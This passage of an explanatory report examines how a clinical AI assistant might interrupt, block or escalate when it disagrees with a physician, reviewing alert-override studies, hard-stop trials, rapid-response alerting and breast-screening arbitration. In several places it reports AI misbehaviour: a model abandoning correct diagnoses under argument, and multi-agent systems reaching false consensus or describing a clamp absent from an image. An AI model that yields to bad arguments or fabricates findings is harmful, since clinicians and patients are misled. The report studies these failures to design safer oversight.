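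An assistant does more good than harm when the share of disagreements in which it is right exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the share of physicians who wrongly gave way, divided by the sum of that share and the share who correctly switched. It is about 36% for CORA as a whole, 46% with apparently supportive citations, and 59% for the dermatologists' AI. These thresholds treat all errors as equally harmful. If wrongly giving way does twice as much harm as a correct switch prevents, CORA's threshold rises to about 52%.

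Before using PE-TER, a hospital could test how physicians respond to its advice on cases with known answers. Physicians would first record their own answers. Researchers would then randomly give them correct or wrong advice on the same cases, so that differences in difficulty couldn't explain the result, and would make the messages equally fluent. Another group should reconsider without any advice, to show how many physicians change their answers on their own. For treatment decisions like Dr. Parker's, specialists could rate the options in advance, as they did in the sepsis experiment.

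Planting AI errors in a study matters because natural ones are too rare to measure reliably how often physicians give way to them. In the CORA study, the physician was right and the AI was wrong in only 48 of 736 decisions, so the true share of such cases in which physicians give way could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 49%. Estimating that share to within 5 percentage points would take about 350 such cases, or more than 5,000 decisions in total at the same rate. The total would need to be even larger because each physician makes several decisions, which are not independent of one another.

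Testers should also ask physicians privately what they believe after reading the advice, and compare their answers with what they order. A physician who changes her order but not her belief has deferred to the AI, and better evidence in the message may not help her much.

Finally, it should record physicians' answers after each message, because these experiments measured how physicians respond to advice, but not how they respond to an assistant that keeps pressing after an override. If PE-TER's second message persuades physicians equally often whether they were right or wrong, it adds pressure without helping them tell good advice from bad, and PE-TER should stop after the first.

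## Interrupting the physician and blocking the order

Dr. Parker can leave PE-TER's disagreement unread, however well it is worded. Hospital software can make that harder by putting a pop-up in the middle of her screen or by holding an order until someone else agrees to it. Hospitals have long used both methods on drug orders. Physicians dismiss most of the pop-ups, and one randomised trial of a block ended early because patients went without drugs they needed.

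### From a silent note to a hard stop

| Form | What the physician must do to proceed | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Silent note in the record | Nothing | Nobody opens it |
| Passive flag, such as a coloured icon beside the order | Nothing | She stops noticing it |
| Pop-up | Close it | She closes it without reading |
| Demand for a reason | Pick or type a reason | She picks whichever is quickest |
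| Hard stop | Change the order, meet a condition or get someone's agreement | A patient who needs the treatment waits for it, or she finds a way round |

The pop-up and the demand for a reason are both soft stops, because the physician can get past them by herself. People use "hard stop" loosely. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study, uses it for any alert that a prescriber has to respond to, even if only by ticking a box. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* uses it only for alerts that block the order, which is what it means here.

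In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians responded much more to reminders that interrupted them than to passive ones. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that randomised trials supported only interruptive alerts, although passive ones had done well in weaker studies.

An interruption may hold a physician's attention only briefly. In *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology*, clinicians spent a median of seven seconds on pop-ups about how a patient's genes affect a drug, and dismissed 42% of them, though there were only 26 of these pop-ups. Most people read about 30 words in seven seconds, which is less than half the length of PE-TER's stated concern about the embolism, so a pop-up would have to begin with the request for an ultrasound.

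Asking for a reason makes the physician think a little longer. *SimClinician* (2025), a paper on AI for psychologists, cites evidence that having to justify an exception reduces inappropriate prescribing. A reason also gives an assistant something to reassess, but people often leave it out. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of overrides had no reason recorded in the software.

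Software can also steer an order without interrupting anyone. Some opioid prescriptions in North Carolina open with three, five or seven days' supply already filled in. A heparin form that filled in the right dose for the patient's weight would probably prevent many tenfold overdoses without an alert.

### How often physicians override alerts

Alert fatigue sets in when warnings take up so much time and attention that physicians dismiss the important ones along with the rest. The software in the two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Clinicians overrode 95% of all inpatient and outpatient alerts.

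Papers on clinical AI often state that clinicians override between 46% and 96% of drug alerts. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), for example, opens with this range before arguing that developers should learn from overrides. The range comes from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of 23 observational studies. Its ends are the lowest and highest rates in individual studies, so readers cannot infer a typical rate from the range or its midpoint. The top figure, 96.2%, comes from two months at a single academic medical centre in 2013.

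Override rates have barely changed in a long time. A 2006 review cited in *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* already found rates of 49% to 96%. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings.

A high override rate doesn't show that physicians are careless, because many of the alerts may deserve to be dismissed. In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or physicians went back through the charts to judge whether each override was appropriate. The table gives the range across studies.

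| Subject of the alert | How often clinicians overrode it | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46%–95% | 63.4%–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3%–95.6% | 0%–95% |
| Dose | 82%–96.8% | 43.9%–88.8% |
| Drugs that are risky for older people | 2.1%–87.1% | 14.3%–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4%–97.1% | 27%–87.5% |

Across all types of alert, the share of dismissals judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, but each study used its own criteria, which may partly explain why the figure for drug interactions was 0% in one study and 95% in another. Even so, physicians were mostly right to dismiss allergy warnings, many of which concerned drugs the patient had already taken safely, and were often wrong to dismiss warnings about older patients.

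*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode interaction alerts most often, at practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Reviewers assessed eight overrides from each clinician and judged 68.2% of the 496 appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome (a dangerous drug reaction).

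### Why most alerts are false

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong most of the time when it interrupts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that physicians place 100,000 orders, of which 100 are dangerous. The detector catches 90 of the dangerous orders and raises a false alarm on 1% of the 99,900 safe ones, which makes 999 false alarms. Only 90 of its 1,089 alerts, or about 8%, are correct.

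The general formula is

share of alerts that are true = r·s / (r·s + (1 − r)·f)

where r is the share of orders that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous orders the software catches, and f is the share of safe orders on which it raises a false alarm. When danger is rare, f matters far more than s. Catching all 100 dangerous orders would raise the share of true alerts only from 8% to 9%. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of safe orders would raise it to 47%.

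Researchers call this share the alert's precision, or positive predictive value. Carli and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry*, reviewed 17 studies and found values from 8% to 83%, mostly between 20% and 40%. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, but the researchers had deliberately chosen alert types that physicians often overrode.

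Alert fatigue makes low precision more harmful, so software that misses more dangerous orders can prevent more harm if it also raises fewer false alarms. If physicians dismiss 95% of alerts, true and false alike, the 90 true alerts in the example protect only four or five patients. Software with a higher threshold for alerting might catch just 60 of the dangerous orders and raise 60 false alarms. If physicians then heeded half of its alerts, it would protect 30 patients.

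A language model could improve on fixed rules, because Carli and colleagues found the highest precision in systems that took account of the patient's other illnesses and test results. It might find in the notes that a patient with a listed penicillin allergy has since taken penicillin without trouble, and so not interrupt the order. But a model can also check for many more kinds of danger than a set of rules can, and each check adds a chance of a false alarm. If an assistant checked every order for 50 dangers, with an independent false-alarm rate of 0.1% for each, it would interrupt about one safe order in 20.

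### A block that worked too well

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested something close to a hard stop at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. It targeted the combination of warfarin, an anticoagulant, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was one of very few drug interactions known to matter, so it was a good candidate for a block. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) gives a fuller account.

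The trial randomised nearly 2,000 clinicians, almost all of them resident physicians. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was already hospital policy. In the intervention group, the clinician saw an on-screen message that the order could not go through. The clinician could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems.

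The researchers defined the desired response as not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way after 57.2% of 194 alerts in the intervention group. In the control group, the software silently recorded 148 orders that would have triggered the alert, and clinicians did not reorder after 13.5% of them. After adjustment for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts to the same clinician, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

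The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because of four patients in the intervention group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as protection against infection. The other two waited one and three days for warfarin. None of the four came to harm as a result. The board had at first doubted that the trial was ethical, because its members were so sure the block would work that they did not want to deny it to the control group.

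Four of the 52 patients for whom the block appeared, or about one in 13, had a serious delay. Nobody counted the bleeds that the block prevented, and Strom and Schinnar accept that its benefits may or may not have outweighed the delays. The ten-minute measure can't settle this either, because it counts as a success any case where the clinician gave up on a drug the patient needed. It may also understate the effect of the pharmacists' phone calls, which could have changed an order after the ten minutes had passed.

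The alert's wording may explain some of the delays. Clinicians who urgently needed to order the antibiotic saw an instruction to contact the pharmacy, but those ordering warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic saw only that the order would go through if they stopped the antibiotic. Yet Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some people who have HIV.

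A block therefore needs a fast way past it, and the message has to describe that route for every patient whose order might be stopped. Penn Medicine describes the route in this trial as "deliberately inconvenient". Physicians might use an easier route every time, which would turn the block back into a pop-up. The trial is somewhat reassuring, because clinicians claimed the *Pneumocystis* exception, which needed no phone call, for only seven of the 194 alerts. A block can also be quick to lift and still require approval, since a pharmacist who answers at once can approve a necessary combination in a minute and refuse a tenfold overdose just as fast.

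Powers and colleagues later reviewed the research on hard stops. According to TechTarget, they concluded that hard stops have an important role, but that designers need to test them with users and look carefully for harm. The researchers in one of the reviewed studies thought the clinicians had accepted the blocks because the blocks were so rare.

Blocks also prompt workarounds, and software can stop only the orders that pass through it. *Development to implementation to evaluation* describes an alert about intravenous fluids that would not appear if a clinician ordered the fluid aloud during an urgent resuscitation. A spoken order lets a physician get past a mistaken block, but it also bypasses a correct one, along with every other check in the software.

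### Pop-ups about failing kidneys

An alert that doesn't block an order can still fail to help, or even do harm. Acute kidney injury is an abrupt loss of kidney function that causes no symptoms of its own, so staff often miss it. Software can detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Many hospitals introduced an alert for it, which seemed an easy improvement.

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up alert on 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. For half of the patients, the alert appeared whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the chart. It linked to suggested tests but gave no advice specific to the patient. Clinicians who indicated that they agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis didn't see it again for 48 hours. Within two weeks, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the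 others had died, needed dialysis or got worse, so the alert made no detectable difference overall.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those receiving usual care. These hospitals had only 765 of the patients, and the researchers separated teaching from non-teaching hospitals only after seeing that results varied between hospitals, which makes a chance finding more likely. Across all six hospitals, 8.9% of patients died in each group. But the difference at the non-teaching hospitals was large (P = 0.003), and the risk of death remained 58% higher after adjustment for patients' characteristics. The death rate without alerts also matched the rate at those hospitals two years earlier, so an unusually low death rate in the usual-care group doesn't explain the difference.

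Wilson and colleagues looked for a cause of the deaths but didn't find one. Neither extra intravenous fluids nor the number of other alerts explained them. They suggest that the pop-up may have distracted clinicians from more important problems or led them to do something unnecessary, perhaps for fear of being sued. They also caution against blaming the hospitals' non-teaching status. The ethics boards had waived patients' consent because they assumed that an alert carried minimal risk. The researchers now consider that assumption wrong.

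Later trials tested more specific messages. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested a pop-up that listed which of the patient's drugs might be damaging the kidneys. Clinicians stopped at least one such drug within a day for 61.1% of patients in the alert group and 55.9% of those in the comparison group. Kidney damage worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients on proton pump inhibitors, a common type of stomach medicine, seemed to benefit from the alert, but stopping the medicine accounted for only about a tenth of that benefit.

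In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) sent alerts to clinicians' phones at a hospital in Nanjing, up to three times per patient. The alerts changed care considerably. In the alert group, 82.6% of patients received new intravenous fluids, compared with 61.8% of the others, and fewer received painkillers that can harm the kidneys. But kidney function was no better in the alert group, and deaths did not differ significantly. The researchers excluded about half of the patients after randomisation because the software had enrolled people who didn't qualify, which makes these results less reliable.

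*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts did not significantly reduce deaths. Dialysis was 16% more common with alerts, though this evidence had very low certainty and some of the extra dialysis may have been needed. Kidney injury was somewhat less likely to get worse with alerts, especially when they came with care recommendations.

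So an interruption can change what physicians do without helping their patients. It helps only if it prompts a good action. PE-TER would be more justified in interrupting Dr. Parker with "Order a leg ultrasound today" than with "Pulmonary embolism: no anticoagulant ordered". She already knows she hasn't ordered an anticoagulant, and the second alert might push her to prescribe one just to dismiss it.

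### When an AI could justify a block

A block makes sense if the harm it prevents outweighs the harm of the delays it causes. If p is the block's precision, H is the harm it prevents when it is right and D is the harm of delay when it is wrong, then p·H has to exceed (1 − p)·D. H must therefore be more than 11.5 times D at a precision of 8%, but only more than a ninth of D at 90%. H should include only the harm that a pop-up would not have prevented.

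The first condition is that the harm must be severe and hard to reverse. A tenfold overdose of heparin qualifies because it can cause a fatal bleed or permanent brain damage, but a duplicate order for a blood test doesn't.

The block must also be precise. Suppose one order in 1,000 is dangerous and the software catches 90% of those. For 90% of the orders it blocks to be dangerous, it can block no more than about one safe order in 10,000. That is realistic for a check that compares a heparin dose with the patient's weight, but much harder for a judgement about which of two treatments is better.

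An order should be blocked only when the patient can wait for the block to be resolved. A patient who is collapsing from a large embolism can't wait for the pharmacy to answer the phone. Designers can sometimes avoid this delay by blocking the dose but not the drug. The alert window could offer the standard dose, so that treatment starts immediately while somebody checks whether the physician meant to order the larger one.

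Finally, someone other than the AI, usually a pharmacist or a second physician, must be able to lift the block at any hour. GPT-4o gave up almost every correct diagnosis when a simulated clinician argued with it, so a block that a physician could lift by persuading the model would give little protection. If nobody answers within a few minutes, the ordering physician should be able to lift the block herself by giving a reason, which someone reviews the same day.

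Blocking Dr. Parker's plan would fail most of these tests. PE-TER estimates only about a 65% chance that anticoagulation is better, and there is no drug order to stop. PE-TER could only refuse to file the monitoring plan, which would delay the pulse and oxygen checks that protect the patient if Dr. Parker is wrong.

No published trial seems to have tested a language model that can block a physician's order. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studied a model only as an adviser on drug safety in 16 specialties. The nearest example is AI Consult, a system in Kenya described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Its most serious warnings are red pop-ups that the clinician has to acknowledge, but these are still soft stops because the clinician can then proceed.

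Until somebody runs such a trial, a hospital would do better to block orders with a fixed rule and use the language model to find reasons to lift the block. A fixed rule treats the same order the same way every time, and staff can inspect it when it goes wrong. With warfarin and the antibiotic, for example, the model could point the pharmacist to a note that the patient has HIV and needs protection against *Pneumocystis*.

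A hospital that wanted to give a model this power could first run the block silently, much as the kidney trials recorded alerts that nobody saw. Pharmacists would review every order it would have stopped and estimate the block's precision and how long the delays would have been. They would have to keep checking after the hospital switched it on. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, staff said their organisation counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed, whatever happened to patients, and that it rarely retired old alerts. A block should expire on a set date unless somebody can show that it still does more good than harm.

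## Taking the disagreement to another person

A hard stop forces the physician to find someone who can lift it. An assistant can also tell one of the physician's colleagues about the disagreement without holding up the order. This is escalation, the last step in the human chain of command. Philosophers have made most of the arguments for it. The closest trials test software for a slightly different task, warning hospital staff about patients who are getting worse.

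### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose using AI as a routine second opinion on diagnoses. If the AI agrees with the physician, she goes ahead. If it contradicts her, she must consult another physician. They call this the "rule of disagreement".

Kempt and Nagel start from how two physicians settle a disagreement. The physicians exchange reasons until one changes her mind or both see that they need more evidence. Kempt and Nagel doubt that an AI can take part in this, because it responds to data and not to a physician's reasons. They compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a dissenting diagnosis and then dies before anyone can discuss it. The physician shouldn't simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it, but she shouldn't dismiss it without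 a reason either. A living colleague can discuss the case with her and share responsibility for the result.

Language models have weakened part of this argument, since PE-TER can explain its recommendation and respond to Dr. Parker's objections. Many disagreements could therefore end without a third person. But models also give in to bad arguments, so an agreement reached this way may be worthless. An escalation rule should use the assessment the AI saved before the physician objected, updated only for new evidence or a sound new argument. Otherwise, a physician could avoid review by arguing until the model agreed.

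In a later paper with Heilinger, Kempt and colleagues set conditions for a "meaningful" disagreement. The physician must be able to follow the machine's reasoning and accept that her own knowledge is limited, and both positions must have a reasonable basis. They illustrate this with three breast cancer cases. In one, the physician has miscopied the patient's earlier treatment from the file. In another, the machine has misread the images and reports late-stage cancer in a patient who feels well. In the third, the physician sees no cancer and the machine reports an early one, but she can understand why. If a hospital applied these conditions together with the rule of disagreement, only the third case would need a second physician, because correcting the error would settle the other two.

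### What the reviews would cost

Suppose a hospital handles 1,000 cases a day and the AI disagrees with the physician in 10% of them. A rule that every disagreement must be reviewed would require 100 reviews a day. At ten minutes each, they would take nearly 17 hours, or the full working day of two physicians.

A tie-break helps only if the reviewer is more accurate on the disputed cases than the physician who would otherwise decide. Suppose the reviewer picks the right side in 80 of the 100 disputes. If the original physicians were right in 50, the reviews would produce 30 more correct decisions a day, each one taking about half an hour's work. But if the original physicians were right in 90, the reviews would produce 10 fewer correct decisions.

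Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying too, since a physician and an AI may reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence. They argue that if disagreements require another physician, then so do agreements, and the AI saves no time. In the example, the hospital would need 1,000 reviews a day. Checking a 2% sample of the 900 agreements instead would add only 18 reviews.

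Asking a second physician to review the case can also delay treatment. Pozzi and colleagues point out that treatment for an embolism has to start promptly, and that a second physician might propose yet another treatment. But unlike a hard stop, a review doesn't have to hold up the physician's plan. Dr. Parker could start monitoring at once, and the delay would matter only if the reviewer then preferred the drug.

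A reviewer who knows what the AI recommended may also be less independent than she seems. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists often followed a wrong suggestion that they believed came from an AI. The reviewer should therefore probably study the record and write down her own view before seeing either opinion. This is straightforward for a scan but harder for a treatment decision, because the reviewer also needs to know what the patient wants and may have to learn it from Dr. Parker.

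### Who could receive the disagreement

The recipient has to be able to settle the disagreement before the patient comes to harm. The rapid response team is usually the fastest. *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* describes it as a small group, typically of critical care doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists, available at any hour to patients outside intensive care. Boniatti (2016) says in *Advances in performance, more benefits... the perspectives of rapid response teams* that the team should preferably assess the patient within five minutes of a call. The other times in the table are rough estimates and would vary between hospitals.

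| Recipient | What they can do | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Check a dose or interaction, query the order and suggest another drug | Minutes, if the pharmacy is open |
| Second reader, such as another radiologist | Read the scan again independently | Within an hour if urgent, otherwise a day or more |
| Charge nurse | See the patient, arrange closer observation and call the physician | Minutes |
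| Rapid response team | Examine the patient, start urgent treatment and arrange intensive care | About five minutes |
| Supervisor or senior physician | Discuss the plan with the physician and change it if necessary | Minutes to hours, slower at night |
| Patient | Say which risks matter most, refuse treatment or ask for another opinion | At once, if well enough to talk |

In the embolism case, a second radiologist could help if Dr. Parker and PE-TER disagreed about whether the scan showed a clot. A pharmacist could advise on the dose for someone with kidney disease. If the patient's oxygen level fell overnight, the assistant should alert the rapid response team immediately, whoever was right about the drug. A charge nurse could make monitoring safer but couldn't prescribe an anticoagulant.

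If Dr. Parker and PE-TER agree on the risks but weigh them differently, the patient is the right person to ask. Dr. Parker should normally have that conversation, because an unexpected message from the assistant could frighten the patient. Patients also may not regard the AI as a second opinion. In the interview study *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, some did, but one said that only another person could give a second opinion and that the technology's advice was "just data".

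### Warnings that go to a nurse first

Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, uses software called Advance Alert Monitor in its 21 hospitals in Northern California. Every hour, the software estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. If the risk reaches 8%, it alerts a specially trained nurse who works off site. This nurse reviews the record and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the physician. The physician decides what to do, and the off-site nurse continues to follow the patient. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time in-hospital alerts associated with lower patient mortality*, this arrangement spares bedside staff unnecessary interruptions.

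*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) evaluated the system as it spread through 19 of the hospitals. The study compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient would have triggered an alert if the hospital had already been using the system. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for severity of illness and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system. Escobar and colleagues estimate that the system prevented about 520 deaths a year.

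The software produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or ten a day in a hospital with 350. A small team can manage that many, but the software detected only 49% of the patients who deteriorated.

The study was not randomised, and patients' treatment did not clearly differ between the groups, so nobody knows which part of the programme helped. Escobar and colleagues can't rule out a general change in the hospitals' culture. They also mention a smaller randomised trial by Kollef and colleagues, in which sending alerts to a rapid response team shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths.

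Other hospitals have since reported similar results. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients at Risk Earlier* describes a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. Software updated each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerted the rapid response team directly. Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the team attended 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the hospitals bypassed the attending physician and the bedside nurse to reduce their workload and avoid delays. The study compared patients before and after the change, and the hospitals had also trained their staff, so the software may not account for all of the improvement. Duke University Hospital uses a similar design, which sends 8.7 notifications a day to one charge nurse, according to DIHI, the university's health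 innovation institute.

The best randomised evidence comes from CONCERN, a system that doesn't rely on an intermediary. It estimates a patient's risk from nurses' records, including how often they check on the patient, and Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* says it makes the nurses' concern visible to the whole care team. NEJM Journal Watch reports that a trial in 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, found mortality of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it. An AI's warning can therefore help patients without going through a third person. The main advantage of the Kaiser arrangement may be that it protects other staff from alerts.

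None of these studies tested what happens when a machine reports a disagreement with a physician. Physicians often learn something new from a warning about a failing patient. But if PE-TER contacted a colleague about Dr. Parker's plan, the colleague would be asking Dr. Parker to reconsider a decision she had already made, which she might resent. It is still reasonable to infer that hospitals should copy the off-site nurse's role. Someone in that role could review the day's 100 disagreements, discard those where the AI had plainly made an error or the physician's plan was defensible, and contact physicians only about the rest.

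### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening already has a routine way to settle disagreements. In double reading, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third radiologist or a panel arbitrates if they differ. Kempt and Nagel cite Germany, where screening automatically includes a second reading, partly because doctors' readings vary considerably and partly because missed cancers and false alarms can both do serious harm. They think an AI could take over the second reading, with another physician deciding when its reading contradicts the first.

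In an invented example, a radiologist and an AI each read mammograms from 1,000 women. The radiologist marks 40 as suspicious and the AI marks 50, with 20 in common. An arbiter reads the 50 mammograms on which they disagree, whereas a second radiologist would have read all 1,000. If two of the 30 women marked only by the AI have cancer, the arbiter could catch cancers that the radiologist missed. An arbiter who routinely dismissed the AI's marks would miss them too, and one who routinely accepted the marks would recall 28 healthy women for further tests. Nobody would look again at the 930 mammograms that both readers cleared.

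Mammography suits arbitration unusually well. All the readers have the same image, a biopsy or a later cancer can show who was right, and a screening result can usually wait a few days. In a dispute about whether Dr. Parker's patient has a clot, everyone can also look at the same image, and later evidence can sometimes show who was right. But in a dispute about whether to treat the clot, the physicians may have different information, and the outcome may not show who was right.

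### Why a second AI may only repeat the first

A hospital could avoid most of the cost by sending disagreements to another AI. Some medical systems already have several language models play specialists who discuss a case and agree on an answer. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu et al., 2025) examined six such systems on 14,400 cases. In 98.42% of cases, the agents repeated earlier views at some point when they should have gone back to the evidence. In 28.76%, the system relied on an agent's assigned role when it should have checked the case, although an agent called "radiologist" is only a model told to act as one.

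In one case, an agent correctly saw that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged. Two others read them as normal, and the system adopted their answer. Zhu, Gu and colleagues found that an incorrect majority overrode a correct minority in 5.11% of cases. In another case, an agent chose the right answer but described a surgical clamp that wasn't in the image. The others built on that mistake until all the agents agreed on a wrong answer.

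An AI did the auditing, and when medical experts checked its work on 400 cases, they found that it had missed six failures and wrongly reported 48. The true rates may therefore be somewhat lower. Repeating a view is harmless when the view is correct, but a physician who saw only the final agreement would not know whether any agent had checked the evidence.

Using a different model helps only partly. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Chance would give 33% on a question with four options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. A hospital that bought the two best models might therefore find their errors less independent than it expected.

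Consulting more models doesn't necessarily produce a better answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote didn't always select it.

Asking a model to check itself is probably the weakest option. *Verification Mirage* (2026) showed models wrong answers to questions about medical images without revealing where the answers came from. The models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

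A second AI could still help decide which cases a person should review. It should come from a different developer and see the patient's record without the first AI's answer or the physician's. Disagreement between the two AIs is a reason to look at the case again, but nobody should count their agreement as a second physician's opinion. Researchers would need to test this arrangement on real disputes, since the evidence for it comes from exam-style questions.

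### How escalation could backfire

Physicians may feel watched by an assistant that can report them to a colleague. One physician in the sepsis experiment felt judged even by an AI that could only give advice, and spent longer on the case as a result. Others might respond by avoiding the assistant.

Kempt and colleagues expect that a physician who has to justify every conflict with an AI will become reluctant to suggest riskier diagnoses, such as rare diseases. She may also wait for the AI's diagnosis and adjust her own to match. Kempt and Nagel acknowledge a similar danger in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021) and suggest software that responds only after the physician has given her own diagnosis. That would stop her from copying the AI's answer in that case, but she could still learn what it tends to recommend and avoid contradicting it in future.

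Escalation could also discourage physicians from explaining themselves. If Dr. Parker tells PE-TER that she is unsure about the bleeding risk, she gives it a reason to involve her supervisor. She gives it much less reason if she types only "monitor overnight", but PE-TER then loses information it needs to judge whether she is right. Edmondson's study of drug errors suggests that physicians could hold back in this way, because staff on punitive wards seemed less willing to report their mistakes.

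No published study seems to have tested these predictions. A hospital could do so by turning escalation on in randomly chosen wards and leaving it off in others, then comparing how often physicians consulted the assistant, how much they told it and how often they disagreed with it. If disagreements became rarer in the wards with escalation but decisions didn't improve, physicians would probably be hiding their views.

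The risk is a reason to escalate rarely, but not to rule out escalation. Pharmacists already phone physicians about dangerous orders, and most physicians presumably prefer such a call to harming a patient. Hospitals should also keep these reviews out of physicians' performance records, except where a pattern of serious errors puts patients at risk.

### What an escalation rule must state

No study has tested a complete rule for escalating disagreements between an AI and a physician. The rule proposed here is inferred from the evidence on alerts, second opinions and speaking up, and its thresholds are invented.

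By the morning after admission, the ultrasound of Dr. Parker's patient has shown a clot in a thigh vein, and PE-TER has sent its firm warning. Dr. Parker hasn't replied, and the plan is still to give no anticoagulant.

| Part of the rule | What it could state |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The AI is at least 90% sure that the plan is worse, the plan adds at least 10 in 100 to the risk of serious harm, and the physician hasn't answered the concern |
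| Recipient | The senior physician on call, then a named deputy |
| Time limit | 30 minutes for the treating physician to reply, then 30 minutes for each recipient |
| Notice | The treating physician sees the message when it goes out and can add her reasons |
| End point | The recipient and the treating physician agree on a plan, or the recipient decides |

The trigger must separate serious disputes from ordinary ones. In its firm warning, PE-TER is 95% sure and estimates that the current plan adds about 24 percentage points to the combined risk of a clot or a major bleed. The previous evening, it was only 65% sure and the difference was about 1 percentage point, so the rule would not have sent its disagreement with Dr. Parker to another person. The rule also would not do so now if she replied that the patient had started bleeding, because that would answer the concern.

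The rule should name a role rather than a person, because the usual supervisor may be asleep or in surgery. It also has to give that role the authority to change the plan. The time limit should depend on how quickly the patient could come to harm. Thirty minutes may be reasonable for a stable patient, but if this patient collapses, the assistant should call the rapid response team and notify Dr. Parker at the same time.

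The assistant should tell Dr. Parker before it contacts her colleague, because she may have a good reason that isn't in the record and is more likely to keep using an assistant that doesn't report her in secret. The message to her colleague should present both positions fairly. It could read, "The ultrasound shows a thigh clot, and the patient is not on an anticoagulant. I recommend starting one. Dr. Parker chose monitoring last night because of a previous bleed and has not yet replied to this result."

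Escalation needs an end point, because otherwise the assistant could keep contacting people until one of them agreed with it. If the senior physician sides with Dr. Parker, PE-TER can keep its assessment, but it should carry out the plan and not escalate again unless something changes. If nobody answers, the message should go to whoever is responsible for urgent cases in the hospital at that hour.

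## Trials of an AI that checks clinicians' decisions in Kenya

Since 2024, Penda Health, a private company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has used a language model to check its clinicians' decisions. The system, AI Consult, reads the record during a visit and raises an objection when it finds a likely error. Researchers have studied it in tens of thousands of real visits, and one randomised trial followed patients for two weeks to test whether it improved their outcomes.

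The users are clinical officers, not physicians. In Kenya they study for three years, spend a supervised year as interns, and then diagnose and prescribe independently. An officer may gain more from good advice than Dr. Parker would, and may find bad advice harder to resist. The patients also differ, since most came in with infections and many would have recovered whatever the officer did. Many of the alerts were about things an officer had overlooked, such as an untreated anaemia, and few were about anything like a specialist's considered choice between two defensible treatments.

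### A button that officers often didn't press

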